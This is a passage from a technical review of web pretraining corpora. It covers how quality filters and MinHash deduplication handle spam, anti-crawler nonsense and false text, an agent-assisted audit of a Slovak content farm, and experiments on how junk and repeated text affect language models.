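| Spam / Ads | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Content listing | 7.9% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| Listicle | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |

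The corpus contains 4.4 billion tokens of spam. FineWeb-Edu's selection kept about 150 million of them, so it removed roughly 97%. DCLM's kept about 420 million, so it removed roughly 90%, while a random selection of the same size would have removed 85%. A spam token was about two-thirds as likely as an average token to pass DCLM's classifier.

The remaining 0.5% may also be an overestimate of the spam in FineWeb-Edu's selection, since a few school worksheets mislabelled as spam could make up much of it.

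The rest of the table partly explains why DCLM's classifier lets more spam through than FineWeb-Edu's. DCLM's selection has a larger share of comment sections and creative writing than the original corpus, while FineWeb-Edu's has a larger share of knowledge articles. DCLM's classifier also keeps subjects that FineWeb-Edu's largely drops. The share of pages on adult topics rose from 1.1% to 1.3% with DCLM's classifier and fell to almost nothing with FineWeb-Edu's. Games, which includes gambling, rose from 3.0% to 4.7% with DCLM's and fell to 0.6% with FineWeb-Edu's.

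The rest of the explanation is inference. A page about an online casino teaches no school subject, so it scores badly with FineWeb-Edu's classifier however well it is written. DCLM's classifier doesn't require a page to teach one. A lot of spam is written in the same friendly, helpful tone as chatbot replies, and "you have come to the right place!" could come from either. A program that counts words and word pairs would have trouble telling them apart. Checking this explanation would require reading a sample of the spam that passed.

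Wettig and colleagues trained models on random pages that matched the mix of topics and formats each classifier had selected. These models showed 84% of the benchmark improvement from FineWeb-Edu's classifier, but only 35% of the improvement from DCLM's. So FineWeb-Edu's classifier works largely by choosing certain kinds of page, and it seldom chooses spam. DCLM's classifier depends more on differences between pages of the same kind.

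However, DCLM's classifier cut product pages and content listings much more than FineWeb-Edu's did. Together with "Spam / Ads", these formats make up 21.6% of the original corpus, 9.8% of FineWeb-Edu's selection and 5.8% of DCLM's. If WebOrganizer labels download-bait pages as product pages, which is quite possible, DCLM's classifier could be the better filter against them.

### Nonsense and falsehood

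Text generated to trap or mislead AI crawlers is a useful test of rules and quality classifiers because it is certain to be worthless. Nepenthes, the maze generator, strings words together according to which words tend to follow each other in a sample text, so each phrase sounds normal but the text as a whole means nothing.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that a reconstruction of FineWeb's pipeline kept 5.6% of pages freshly generated by the maze program Nepenthes when the sample text was old books, and 6.7% when it was web pages. The pipeline kept none from Iocaine, another maze program, whose pages have titles and links but no article.

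For comparison, the reconstruction kept 8.7% of unfiltered Common Crawl pages. About 28% of the unfiltered pages were in English, so the rate for English pages must have been around 31%. By that standard, the filters do work against the maze, since an English page from the crawl was roughly five times as likely to pass as a page of nonsense.

The maze page that did get into FineWeb contains incoherent text that the filters missed. One sentence includes the words "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population", and goes on to mention Las Vegas. FineWeb's language classifier scored the page 0.985 for English, far above the minimum of 0.65, which is reasonable because the words are English.

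Another maze did much better. A blogger had built it without Nepenthes, and the reconstructed pipeline kept 69.1% of its archived pages. To find out why, the researchers copied the page layout, filled it with their own generated nonsense, and changed one feature at a time:

| Version of the page | Share kept by FineWeb's pipeline |
|---|---|
| Original layout | 91.9% |
| No full stops at the ends of paragraphs | 16.4% |
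| Some common stop words removed | 4.2% |
| Shorter paragraphs | 0.3% |
| More symbols | 0.0% |
| Sixty links on each page | 91.9% |

The text is equally meaningless in every row. The links make no difference because the extraction program treats them as navigation and removes them. But the researchers applied C4's rules to the full text of the page, and there sixty links cut the survival rate from 49.2% to 28.6%. Good extraction can therefore help a spam page by removing clutter that a later rule would have caught.

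A learned quality classifier is better at rejecting nonsense, but still lets some through. The full DCLM pipeline kept none of the nonsense pages in their original layout. When the pages had shorter paragraphs, it kept 4.4% of them, compared with 0.2% of unfiltered Common Crawl pages.

False text is a different problem because it can make perfect sense. Poison Fountain is a service that feeds crawlers readable text and code with deliberate errors. One example is a fluent report of a baseball game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a team that does not exist. Three people checked 158 of the service's text documents and found a defect in 69.6% of them and an invented fact in 41.8%.

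FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave Poison Fountain's false text an average score of 1.21, slightly higher than the 1.14 for ordinary FineWeb pages. DCLM's classifier on its own would have kept 42.6% of the false text, but only 11.2% of the English pages from the unfiltered crawl.

FineWeb's complete pipeline kept 13.0% of the text, and DCLM's kept 0.1%. Much of the text looks like technical documentation, and most of it was removed because it failed the Gopher rule that requires words to contain letters, not because of its errors. C4's pipeline, which lacks that rule, kept 50.8%.

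These filters test a text's layout, vocabulary and resemblance to other texts, but they can't test whether it is true. A filter might remove the Carrow Mill page for its tags or its repeated title, but never for giving the wrong year. If the spammer used a language model to write a smooth 300-word description, the page would probably score better, even with the year still wrong. It might do especially well with DCLM's classifier, because that classifier's reference texts were mostly written by a language model too. These are predictions based on how other bad text fared, since none of the studies tested download-bait pages.

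### Good text that filters throw away

The rule that caught Poison Fountain also catches legitimate writing. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested 2,000 real technical documents from seven open-source software projects. The reconstructed FineWeb pipeline kept 0.3% of them and the DCLM pipeline 0.2%, while C4's kept 55.3%. FineWeb's filters removed a far larger share of the real documentation than of Poison Fountain's text, which contains planted errors.

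That result probably overstates the loss for technical writing as a whole. The documents come from only seven projects, and the researchers chose them to match the length of Poison Fountain's texts. The reconstruction is also somewhat stricter than the original pipeline. It rejected 15% of a sample of 2,000 FineWeb documents, all of which had already passed the original. Even so, 0.3% is so low that some real loss seems certain.

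FineWeb-Edu's classifier discards more text, and does so by design, because it selects pages for their educational value. It can therefore reject pages that aren't junk, such as match reports. In the experiment by Wettig and colleagues, sport fell from 7.3% of the corpus to 1.5%, and entertainment from 8.1% to 1.6%. The model trained on this selection did better than one trained on random pages on most benchmarks, but slightly worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations (56.0% against 57.5%).

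The classifier's selection also made models worse at predicting informal writing. Penedo and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On a set of tweets in African American English, perplexity was 247 for a model trained on FineWeb and 575 for one trained on FineWeb-Edu. On tweets by white Americans, it rose less, from 99 to 192.

Developers can replace some of the text they lose to filtering. Olmo 3's pretraining data includes code, mathematical web pages, Wikipedia and 108 million scientific PDFs, which its developers prepared separately from the main web crawl. These sources should make up for much of the missing technical writing. The data includes no separate source of informal conversation, so for that Olmo 3 depends on what the web filters let through.

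## Does deduplication remove template pages?

Deduplication removes exact copies of spam pages that a script produces from a template, but it misses many template pages because their text differs enough. Removing duplicates can also raise the share of junk in a corpus. Deduplication should still have an advantage over rules and quality classifiers against this kind of spam, because it compares pages with one another. Rules and classifiers score each page separately, so they can't detect that ten thousand other pages have nearly the same text.

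### Exact copies

The simplest deduplication programs compute a hash for each document, a short code that depends on every character in it. Identical texts have identical hashes, so a program can find copies by comparing hashes instead of whole pages. With this method, *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found one text 1.8 million times in OSCAR, an older corpus built from Common Crawl. The text begins "In order to login you must be registered" and is probably what remained of many forum pages after text extraction.

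Changing a single character on a page changes its hash, so a script that puts a new book title on every page never produces two pages with the same hash.

Developers can also search for repeated passages inside pages that otherwise differ. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) did this in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* by sorting every position in a corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, which puts repeated passages next to each other. In Google's C4 corpus, 7.18% of tokens belonged to a repeated passage of at least 50 tokens. One 61-word passage of ungrammatical advice on wedding decoration appeared 61,036 times, although C4's makers had already removed some repeated text.

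### Near copies

To find pages that are similar but not identical, most developers use MinHash, a method from 1997. Penedo and colleagues set it up as follows for FineWeb:

1. A program splits each page into overlapping sequences of five words. "You have come to the" is one sequence, and "have come to the right" is the next.
2. A hash function gives every sequence a number that is effectively random, and the program keeps only the smallest number on the page. It repeats this with 112 different functions, so each page ends up with 112 numbers.
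3. The program arranges the numbers in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group.
4. It links duplicates into clusters and keeps one page from each, chosen at random. If page A matches B and B matches C, all three are in the same cluster, even if A and C don't match.

The overlap between two pages, *s*, is the number of different sequences that appear on both pages divided by the number that appear on either. For any one hash function, the two pages have the same smallest number only if the sequence with the smallest number overall is one that they share. The chance of that is *s*. All eight numbers in a group agree with probability s⁸, so a group fails to match with probability 1 − s⁸, and all 14 groups fail with probability (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. The chance that the program matches the pages is therefore

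P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

With FineWeb's settings, the chance that two pages are matched as duplicates is about 5% for an overlap of 0.5, 56% for 0.7, 77% for 0.75, 92% for 0.8 and almost 100% for 0.9. The settings are meant to catch pages that are at least 75% similar. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 numbers per page in 450 groups of 20, which separates similar from dissimilar pages more sharply. Penedo and colleagues accepted a less sharp cut-off for FineWeb to save computation and storage.

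### Two pages from one template

Suppose the script behind the invented page for *A Winter at Carrow Mill* makes a second page for another novel, which also has a five-word title and an author with two names. The year and page count are different. After text extraction, each page has 120 words, and 76 of them are the same on both.

Each changed word changes every five-word sequence that contains it, so the pages overlap less than the amount of shared text suggests. The title appears in full six times, and the author's name five times. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, each page has 108 distinct sequences, and 38 of them appear on both pages. The overlap is therefore 38 out of the 178 distinct sequences across the two pages, or 0.21, and the chance of a match is about 0.006%.

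A page joins a cluster as soon as it matches any other page from the same template, so a page is more likely to join one if its script makes a million pages than if it makes two. But even with an unlimited number of pages, only about 0.3% would match another, because *s* in the formula becomes the share of a page's own sequences that come from the template, which here is 38 out of 108.

The table repeats the calculation for two longer versions of the page. One adds a 400-word guide to downloading that is identical on every page. The other adds the same guide and 100 words of filler that differ on every page.

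| Version | Overlap of two pages | Chance that two pages match | Most that could match with unlimited pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 120 words | 0.21 | 0.006% | 0.3% |
| With a fixed guide | 0.76 | 80% | 99% |
| With a fixed guide and unique filler | 0.56 | 13% | 65% |

MinHash detects templates with long blocks of fixed text. Spammers can evade it by keeping the template short or by adding different filler to each page, and language models can now write that filler for almost no money.

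Some pipelines check each suspected pair again, which protects good pages but also lets more template pages through. Lee and colleagues removed a page only if its edit similarity with another was above 0.8. Edit similarity is 1 minus the edit distance (the number of words or tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other) divided by the length of the longer text. The two short pages differ in 44 of 120 words, so they score about 0.63 and would both stay. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has the same three stages: exact hashing, MinHash and an edit-distance check. When two pages are too similar, it removes the one from the lower-ranked source.

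Deduplication does catch real template pages. Lee and colleagues found two C4 pages selling flights, one from Halifax to Basel and the other from Maui to Dubrovnik, with the same sentences around different place names and dates. MinHash found 280 clusters of more than 5,000 pages each in C4, the largest with 250,933. In *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, the large clusters usually consist of generic text such as disclaimers and terms and conditions.

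A developer could catch more template pages by comparing embeddings, which represent a page's meaning. *CuraWeb* (2026) adds this step after MinHash, but warns against deleting a page because of one close match. Useful reference pages, such as tax pages for different regions and charts of colour codes, also come from templates, and deleting every page with a close match would remove many of them.

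### Why more deduplication made FineWeb worse

Penedo and colleagues first assumed that comparing pages across all their crawls would be better than comparing them within each crawl. After basic filtering, they had about 36 trillion tokens from 96 crawls. Working backwards from the newest crawl, they removed every page that matched one from a newer crawl.

"The FineWeb Datasets" (Penedo et al., 2024) describes a test in which all the Common Crawl snapshots were deduplicated together. This removed as much as 90% of the text from the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens in all. A model trained on 350 billion of the remaining tokens scored little better than one trained on text with no deduplication, and far below one trained on the RefinedWeb corpus.

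To find out why, they looked at one crawl, 2013-48, from late 2013. Deduplication had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text on its own, which reduced it to 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on the result and another on the kept text. The model trained on the kept text did worse. That text had more advertisements and keyword lists, and they later compared it with a better version of the crawl to design FineWeb's rules about lines.

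The likely explanation is that good pages tend to have copies. A useful article stays online for years, so Common Crawl collects it repeatedly, and other sites repost it. A lot of spam appears in only one crawl.

If 1,000 articles each appear in 20 crawls and 1,000 spam pages each appear in one, there are 20,000 copies of articles before deduplication, and spam makes up 4.8% of the pages. Deduplication leaves one copy of each article, which raises spam's share to half. A model trained on a fixed number of tokens will then be trained on far more spam. The oldest crawl is affected most, because the surviving copy of each article is in a newer one.

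Penedo and colleagues chose to deduplicate each crawl separately. This left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them matched one trained on RefinedWeb. They suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of pages, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. They also tried milder methods across all crawls, such as keeping one page per web address or deleting repeated lines, but these all gave worse results than deduplicating each crawl separately.

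The tests probably understate how much leaving duplicates in harms a model. If a page has a copy in each of 100 crawls, a sample of 350 billion tokens out of 20 trillion contains fewer than two of those copies on average. A model trained on all 20 trillion tokens would be trained on all 100 copies.

In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), Fang, Pouransari and colleagues repeated the comparison on DCLM-Baseline, a corpus already filtered by a quality classifier. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens chosen in different ways and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and university subjects. Guessing on MMLU scores 25%.

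| How they chose the text | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Keep or drop each group of duplicates as a whole | 25.1 |
| Remove duplicates from the whole corpus, then sample | 28.5 |
| Keep one copy of each page that had at least seven duplicates | 40.0 |
| Sample at random | 42.2 |

In the random sample, a page with many copies was more likely to appear, but seldom more than once. The result therefore supports the view that copied pages are better on average, while the first row suggests that training on multiple copies is harmful. Fang and colleagues got a still higher score, 46.0, by choosing single copies of pages that had both many duplicates and a high classifier score.

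Very high copy counts, however, are a sign of low quality. FineWeb2, the multilingual counterpart of FineWeb, removes duplicates across all crawls in each language but records how many copies each surviving page had. According to *FineWeb2* (2025), its quality rules rejected an above-average share of French pages with no copies and of the most-copied 0.1%. Most of the other languages checked had a similar pattern. *FineWeb2* therefore suggests repeating pages up to ten times when their copy counts had the lowest rejection rates, and using those with the highest rates only once.

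Olmo 3's developers also remove duplicates first and then choose which pages to repeat. They started with nearly 39 billion documents that had passed their rules:

- Exact hashing removed 67% and left 12.8 billion.
- MinHash, followed by a direct check of the overlap between pages, removed 23% of the rest. From each cluster the developers kept the most recently crawled page.
- A search for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 English words, removed 14% of the remaining text. It kept at least one copy of each passage.

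This left 9.7 billion documents. The developers ran MinHash separately on 32 parts of the corpus, so near copies in different parts could both remain. The passage search would remove a long download guide but not the short Carrow Mill template, whose longest unchanged stretch is about 170 bytes.

After deduplication, a good article and a unique spam page each count once. The developers rely on their quality classifier to raise the share of good pages again.

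### A content farm in Slovak

The Slovak part of FineWeb2 contains a large content farm that passed both the filters and the deduplication. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, found it with the help of Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model. They gave the model tools to count, search and read documents, and asked it to find systematic defects without telling it which ones to look for. In each run it could read up to 300 of the 26.5 million documents. It had to write each finding as a rule that selects the affected documents, so that the researchers could check it.

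Three runs produced seven distinct findings, and all three runs found a farm of 1,408,437 documents on 2,851 subdomains of Firebase, a Google service that hosts websites for free. The subdomain names combine a phrase about money, such as the Slovak for "how to get rich", with random letters. The pages join fragments of financial glossaries, news and unrelated questions and answers, and sometimes switch language halfway through. They average 1,011 words, compared with 438 for the whole corpus, so the farm accounts for 5.32% of the documents but 12.3% of the words.

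The average size of the farm's duplicate clusters was 1.00, which means that MinHash found almost no copies of any page. The model's explanation was that the web addresses were random, but MinHash compares only the text of pages, not their addresses. More likely, each page combines its fragments differently, so any two pages share few of their five-word sequences.

Stricter settings would have increased the farm's share of the corpus. Šuppa and colleagues tried a higher language score, a maximum cluster size of two and a requirement that three other language detectors agree. Of the farm's documents, 86.6% passed all three tests, compared with 52.0% of the rest of the corpus.

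The farm was almost absent before 2022. It grew quickly from late that year, reached 38.7% of the Slovak documents from one crawl in early 2023, and had fallen to 0.39% by the last crawl, in 2024. An average over ten years of crawls can hide a spike like this. A developer who uses only recent crawls could end up with a much larger share of the farm's pages, because the farm made up 15.9% of documents in the eight newest crawls, compared with 0.74% in all the earlier ones.

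The runs also found networks of pornographic spam, whose pages string together search phrases on throwaway domains. These pages make up about 0.39% of the documents. At most 11% of them came from clusters of 100 or more duplicates, so deduplication had also missed most of them. They were most common in 2020 and had nearly disappeared from the newest crawls.

A native speaker then labelled 255 documents without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. A document counted as defective if it was not in Slovak or was unusable.

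| Finding | Documents selected | Judged defective |
|---|---|---|
| Content farm on Firebase | 1,408,437 | 14 of 19 |
| Pornographic spam (three overlapping rules) | 52,354 to 102,474 | 16 of 19, 10 of 12, 20 of 20 |
| Czech or mixed text labelled Slovak (two rules) | 31,795 and 44,251 | 9 of 17, 17 of 21 |
| Translated health articles | 73,835 | 1 of 14 |
| Random documents | none | 2 of 25 |

The rule for the farm selects everything on two Firebase domains, so it probably includes some legitimate sites. If the junk rate of 14 in 19 is typical, about 3.9% of the corpus is junk from the farm, but with so few labels the figure could be between 2.7% and 4.7%.

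The labels did not support the finding about health articles. The model's output described a network of sites that publish machine translations of Russian articles, but the labeller found nearly all of the pages usable. The description of where they came from may still be correct, since a content farm can publish readable text. Partway through labelling, the researchers also clarified in the instructions that fluent pages made only to place links or advertisements count as junk. Twelve of these 14 labels were made before that change.

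Each run cost between $2.21 and $2.84. The seven rules then check the whole corpus in 0.7 seconds on one computer, whereas having the same model label every document would cost between $12,000 and $90,000. This comparison slightly favors the rules, because they use language scores and word counts that other programs had already computed. The model also didn't need to explore freely to find the farm. It proposed the same rule when the researchers just showed it 300 random documents, because about 16 of them would be expected to come from the farm.

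The audit covers one language and doesn't measure how the farm affects a model, but it shows that filtering followed by deduplication can leave more than traces of spam.

### What repeated text does to a model

A model is more likely to memorize duplicated passages if they are left in its training text. Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4, with and without duplicates, and generated 100,000 passages from each model without a prompt. With duplicates in the training text, 1.9% of the generated tokens belonged to passages of 50 tokens or more copied exactly from that text. Without them, the figure was between 0.1% and 0.2%. The models trained without duplicates predicted new text about as well or better, although their training set was smaller.

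Models can memorise text that makes up a tiny share of their training data. The wedding passage appears 61,036 times in C4 but takes up only a few thousandths of one percent of it. Deduplication doesn't entirely solve the problem. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms that it reduces memorisation, but suggests that any method fast enough for a huge corpus will miss some copies.

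Repetition can also make a model worse at predicting other text. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on data that was 90% unique text and 10% copies of a small sample. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when each document in the sample appeared about 100 times, performing nearly as badly as a model with 340 million. Repeating a sample only a few times did little damage, and so did repeating a tiny sample very many times. The researchers suspect that the damage is greatest in between because the sample is small enough to memorise but large enough to use up much of the model's capacity.

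Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, found the same pattern with more modern training methods. Their largest model, with 344 million parameters, did worst at roughly 100 to 150 copies, where it performed like a model trained on unique text with two-thirds as much computation. Larger models reached their worst point at fewer copies, falling from about 1,400 for a model with 34 million parameters to about 155 for the one with 344 million. These models are tiny by current standards, and it is unclear how far the trend continues.

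Both teams repeated whole documents exactly, and the copies made up a tenth of the training text. Template spam usually makes up a smaller share of a filtered corpus, and its pages are rarely identical, so these results can't be used to calculate how much damage template spam does.

Other experiments suggest which kinds of repetition are worst. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a second pass through a corpus is nearly as useful as new text. With the same total amount of repetition, models did worse when the copies were concentrated in fewer documents. Text that was easier to predict also became less useful faster when repeated. Template spam repeats a few passages very often and is highly predictable, but Chai and Xiong did not test it.

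Reworded template pages may still act as duplicates when a large model trains on them. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the changes that different documents would make to a model's parameters in training. In small models, the changes from a document and its translation were often no more similar than those from two unrelated documents, but in more capable models they were clearly more alike. If a content farm had a language model rewrite the same article a thousand times, the versions would escape MinHash, but a capable model might still learn from them much as it would from a thousand copies.

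## Does junk text make a model worse, or only waste training?

Spam that gets through the filters at least wastes training. If it makes up 2.2% of a corpus, as Wettig and colleagues estimated for theirs, about 2.2% of the training computation is used to learn to predict spam. It might also make the model worse than one trained on the good text alone. Researchers can test for this by keeping the amount of good text fixed and adding junk.

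Experiments on whether junk text makes a model worse seem to contradict each other. One from 2024 found that junk could reduce the number of facts a model learned by a factor of 20, while Mohri and colleagues found in 2026 that large enough models did best with no filter. Neither tested spam separately from other junk.

### Counting what a model knows

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly which facts the text contained. A program gave each person a random name, pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. It then wrote a six-sentence biography, choosing each sentence from 50 templates, so the same person's biography was rarely worded the same way twice.

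They measured knowledge in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. There were 300 universities, so knowing which one a person attended is worth log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. Leaving out the name, a whole person is worth

log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits,

where the numbers are the possible pronouns, birth dates, cities, universities, subjects and employers.

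A model gets partial credit for a good guess. If it gives the right university a probability of one quarter, it is 2 bits short of certainty and gets credit for the other 6.2. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the bits for everyone in the training text, including those for their names, and divided the total by the model's parameter count.

Models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when their training included the facts about each person 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it included them 100 times. This held for models with 1 million to 500 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which by one estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

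### Junk biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li then made seven-eighths of the training text junk. The junk was biographies in the same style, drawn from 100 million other invented people, so most of these people appeared about once or not at all. Each useful biography still appeared 100 times, which made training eight times as long.

The table shows roughly how much the models learned about the useful people. The figures for training with junk come from applying the reported reductions to the 1 bit per parameter that models stored without junk.

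| Training text | Appearances of each useful biography | Length of training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| No junk | 1,000 | 10 | 2 |
| Seven-eighths junk | 100 | 8 | 0.05 |
| Seven-eighths junk | 300 | 24 | 0.33 |
| Seven-eighths junk | 600 | 48 | 0.67 |
| Seven-eighths junk | 1,000 | 80 | 0.77 |
| Junk, with a tag on useful text | 100 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Junk, with a tag on useful text | 300 | 24 | 1 |
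| Junk about only 1,000 people | 100 | 8 | 1 |

When each useful fact appeared 100 times in training, adding junk cut the useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of 20, even though the amount of useful text was the same. The junk therefore did more than waste training. Training for longer made up most of the loss, but at 1,000 appearances per fact the model still stored less than half as much useful knowledge as one trained without junk.

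Adding a source tag, in this case one special token at the start of every useful biography, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The model wasn't told what the token meant and had to learn in training that the text after it was worth remembering. Without a tag, the opening words of a biography don't show whether the person will come up again, which is probably why the junk did so much damage.

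Junk about only 1,000 people did no harm, even though it also made up seven-eighths of the text. Each person appeared tens of thousands of times, so the model could learn about them quickly, using little of its capacity. Hernandez and colleagues similarly found that repeating a tiny sample very many times does little damage.

By analogy, a cookie notice that appears on a million pages should be nearly harmless. The invented download-bait page for *A Winter at Carrow Mill* also has a repeated template, but every page from the script has a new title, author, year and page count, much like the harmful biographies. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of such pages. Its seven-eighths share of junk is far larger than any estimate for spam in a filtered corpus, and its junk biographies looked exactly like the useful ones, whereas spam usually looks different from an encyclopedia article.

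### Facts mixed into real web pages

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed similar invented biographies into FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational pages selected from FineWeb. They gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the fact correctly.

As the share of biographies in the training text rose, the models went abruptly from learning almost none of the facts to learning most of them. A model with 410 million parameters got almost no facts right when biographies made up 30% of the text, but about 80% right when they made up 40%. Below the share where this jump occurred, longer training hardly helped. A model with 70 million parameters had still learned almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

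Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. Training reduces the model's average error, so a small model uses its capacity on patterns that help with many tokens. A rare fact becomes worth storing only when the model is large enough to have learned the more useful patterns already. In their theory, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is

f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1),

where M is the model's size and α measures how quickly its error on web text falls as it grows. In their experiment the exponent α + 1 came out at about 1.15, so a model ten times as large could learn facts that were about 14 times as rare. They saw a similar pattern in three families of open models, where the larger models could answer questions about less popular Wikipedia subjects.

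FineWeb-Edu is some of the cleanest web text available, so this competition isn't specific to junk. Removing spam would help simply by raising the share of everything else in the corpus. If spam competes like other text, removing a 2.2% share would help with rare facts about as much as making the model 2% larger.

A corpus can also contain too many facts for a model of a given size. When Gu and colleagues continued training a model on a mixture that included real Wikipedia biographies, discarding half of the biographies quadrupled the number of facts it learned, because each remaining fact appeared more often. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) similarly concluded in *Cram Less to Fit More* that when the facts in the training text exceed a model's capacity, the model remembers fewer of them than it has room for, especially when some facts are much more common than others. Download-bait pages add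 many rare, worthless "facts" to a corpus, so they could worsen this problem, but nobody has measured by how much.

Source tags also help on real web text. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with each page's web address in front of the text did as well on benchmarks after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 100 billion. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that scrambled addresses worked as well as readable ones, so the benefit seems to come from grouping related pages. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), the domain name alone helped, but less than the full address. These are gains in training efficiency and don't show that source tags protect a model against junk.

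### Training on everything

Mohri and colleagues asked which version of a web crawl would produce the best model if computation were unlimited. They trained models of several sizes on their sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, ranging from one filtered only by the stop-word rule to one filtered by the full DCLM-Baseline pipeline. They usually trained the models for many passes through the text.

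Mohri and colleagues scored the models mainly by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss at each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. They averaged it over text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and the machine-written corpus Cosmopedia. All three are much cleaner than the unfiltered sample, so the test did not favour models that had learned to predict junk.

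The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on four of the filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes. But models with 330 million and 1 billion parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text had the lowest loss of all, 3.37.

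The junk may not be why the unfiltered sample did better. The RefinedWeb rules left only about 87 million tokens of the sample and the DCLM-Baseline pipeline about 14 million, so the models trained on them saw the same small amount of text many times. The filters also discard good pages, and keeping those may have helped the unfiltered sample. To check whether the DCLM-Baseline version was too small, the team tried again with 100 million tokens of it, and the unfiltered sample still did better.

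The team also tested for harm more directly by adding two kinds of artificial junk to the unfiltered sample. For the first, they invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and strung them together at random. For the second, they shuffled the words of additional Common Crawl pages.

Shuffled pages and random strings both hurt the 15-million-parameter model, but the damage shrank as models grew. At 330 million parameters, models trained with shuffled pages eventually did better than the model trained without them. The exception was the model trained on the highest ratio, eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text, which had not caught up after 100 billion tokens but was still improving. Shuffled pages still contain information, since "France" and "Paris" tend to appear on the same page. Random strings contain none, and larger models were nearly unaffected by them.

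Mohri and colleagues then estimated when it would be worth training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl pool instead of only the part that passes the RefinedWeb rules. For samples of up to 10 billion tokens, they measured how much training the unfiltered text needed to outperform the filtered text, then extended the trend to the full pool. Two methods gave about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest pretraining runs.

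The two methods give similar amounts of computation but very different model sizes. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. One method assumes four passes through the text, which at 10³⁰ operations implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The other assumes 600 tokens per parameter, which implies about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes. Both extend the trend to a pool 24,000 times larger than any tested, so the estimate is very rough. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important wherever computation is limited, as it is for every developer today.

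### Random errors inside good text

Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, tested the effect of errors scattered through otherwise good text. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 9 billion tokens of web text. They replaced some of the tokens it had to predict with random ones, but left intact the preceding text it used for each prediction.

When half of the target tokens were random, loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59. On average, the model assigned the correct next token about half as much probability as before. Peng and Jin nevertheless describe the increase as modest.

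Most of that increase is to be expected from a model that has learned the language well but has also learned that half of the targets are random. It should assign half of its probability to random tokens, spread over a vocabulary of about 50,000. This halves the probability of the correct token, which raises loss by ln 2, or 0.69. More generally, if a share *e* of the targets is random, loss should rise by −ln(1 − *e*). The table compares this prediction with a set of runs in which Peng and Jin kept the total amount of training fixed.

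| Share of random targets | Predicted rise in loss | Measured rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 23% | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 33% | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The small remaining gap is partly because these models trained on fewer correct tokens. When Peng and Jin trained for longer to keep the number of correct tokens the same, the rise at 50% was 0.72. So the random errors barely affected what the model learned about real text. But they made training unstable, and at 50% the team had to use batches 12 times as large to get the model to learn at all.

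Noise can make training fail, and larger models can be more vulnerable to it. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens into clean documents and trained models with between 480 million and 5.2 billion parameters. In some runs, loss rose sharply and did not recover. This happened more often in larger models, especially those with more layers. With only 5% noise, a 35-layer model failed in 15% of runs, whereas none of the models failed on clean text.

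Zhang and colleagues used an especially disruptive kind of noise, drawn from just five tokens. Adding a normalisation step inside the model, as many developers already do, prevented every failure in the models they tried it on, even with 70% noise. But the noise raised loss on clean text even in runs that did not fail, and training on clean text gave the best results.

### Reconciling the results

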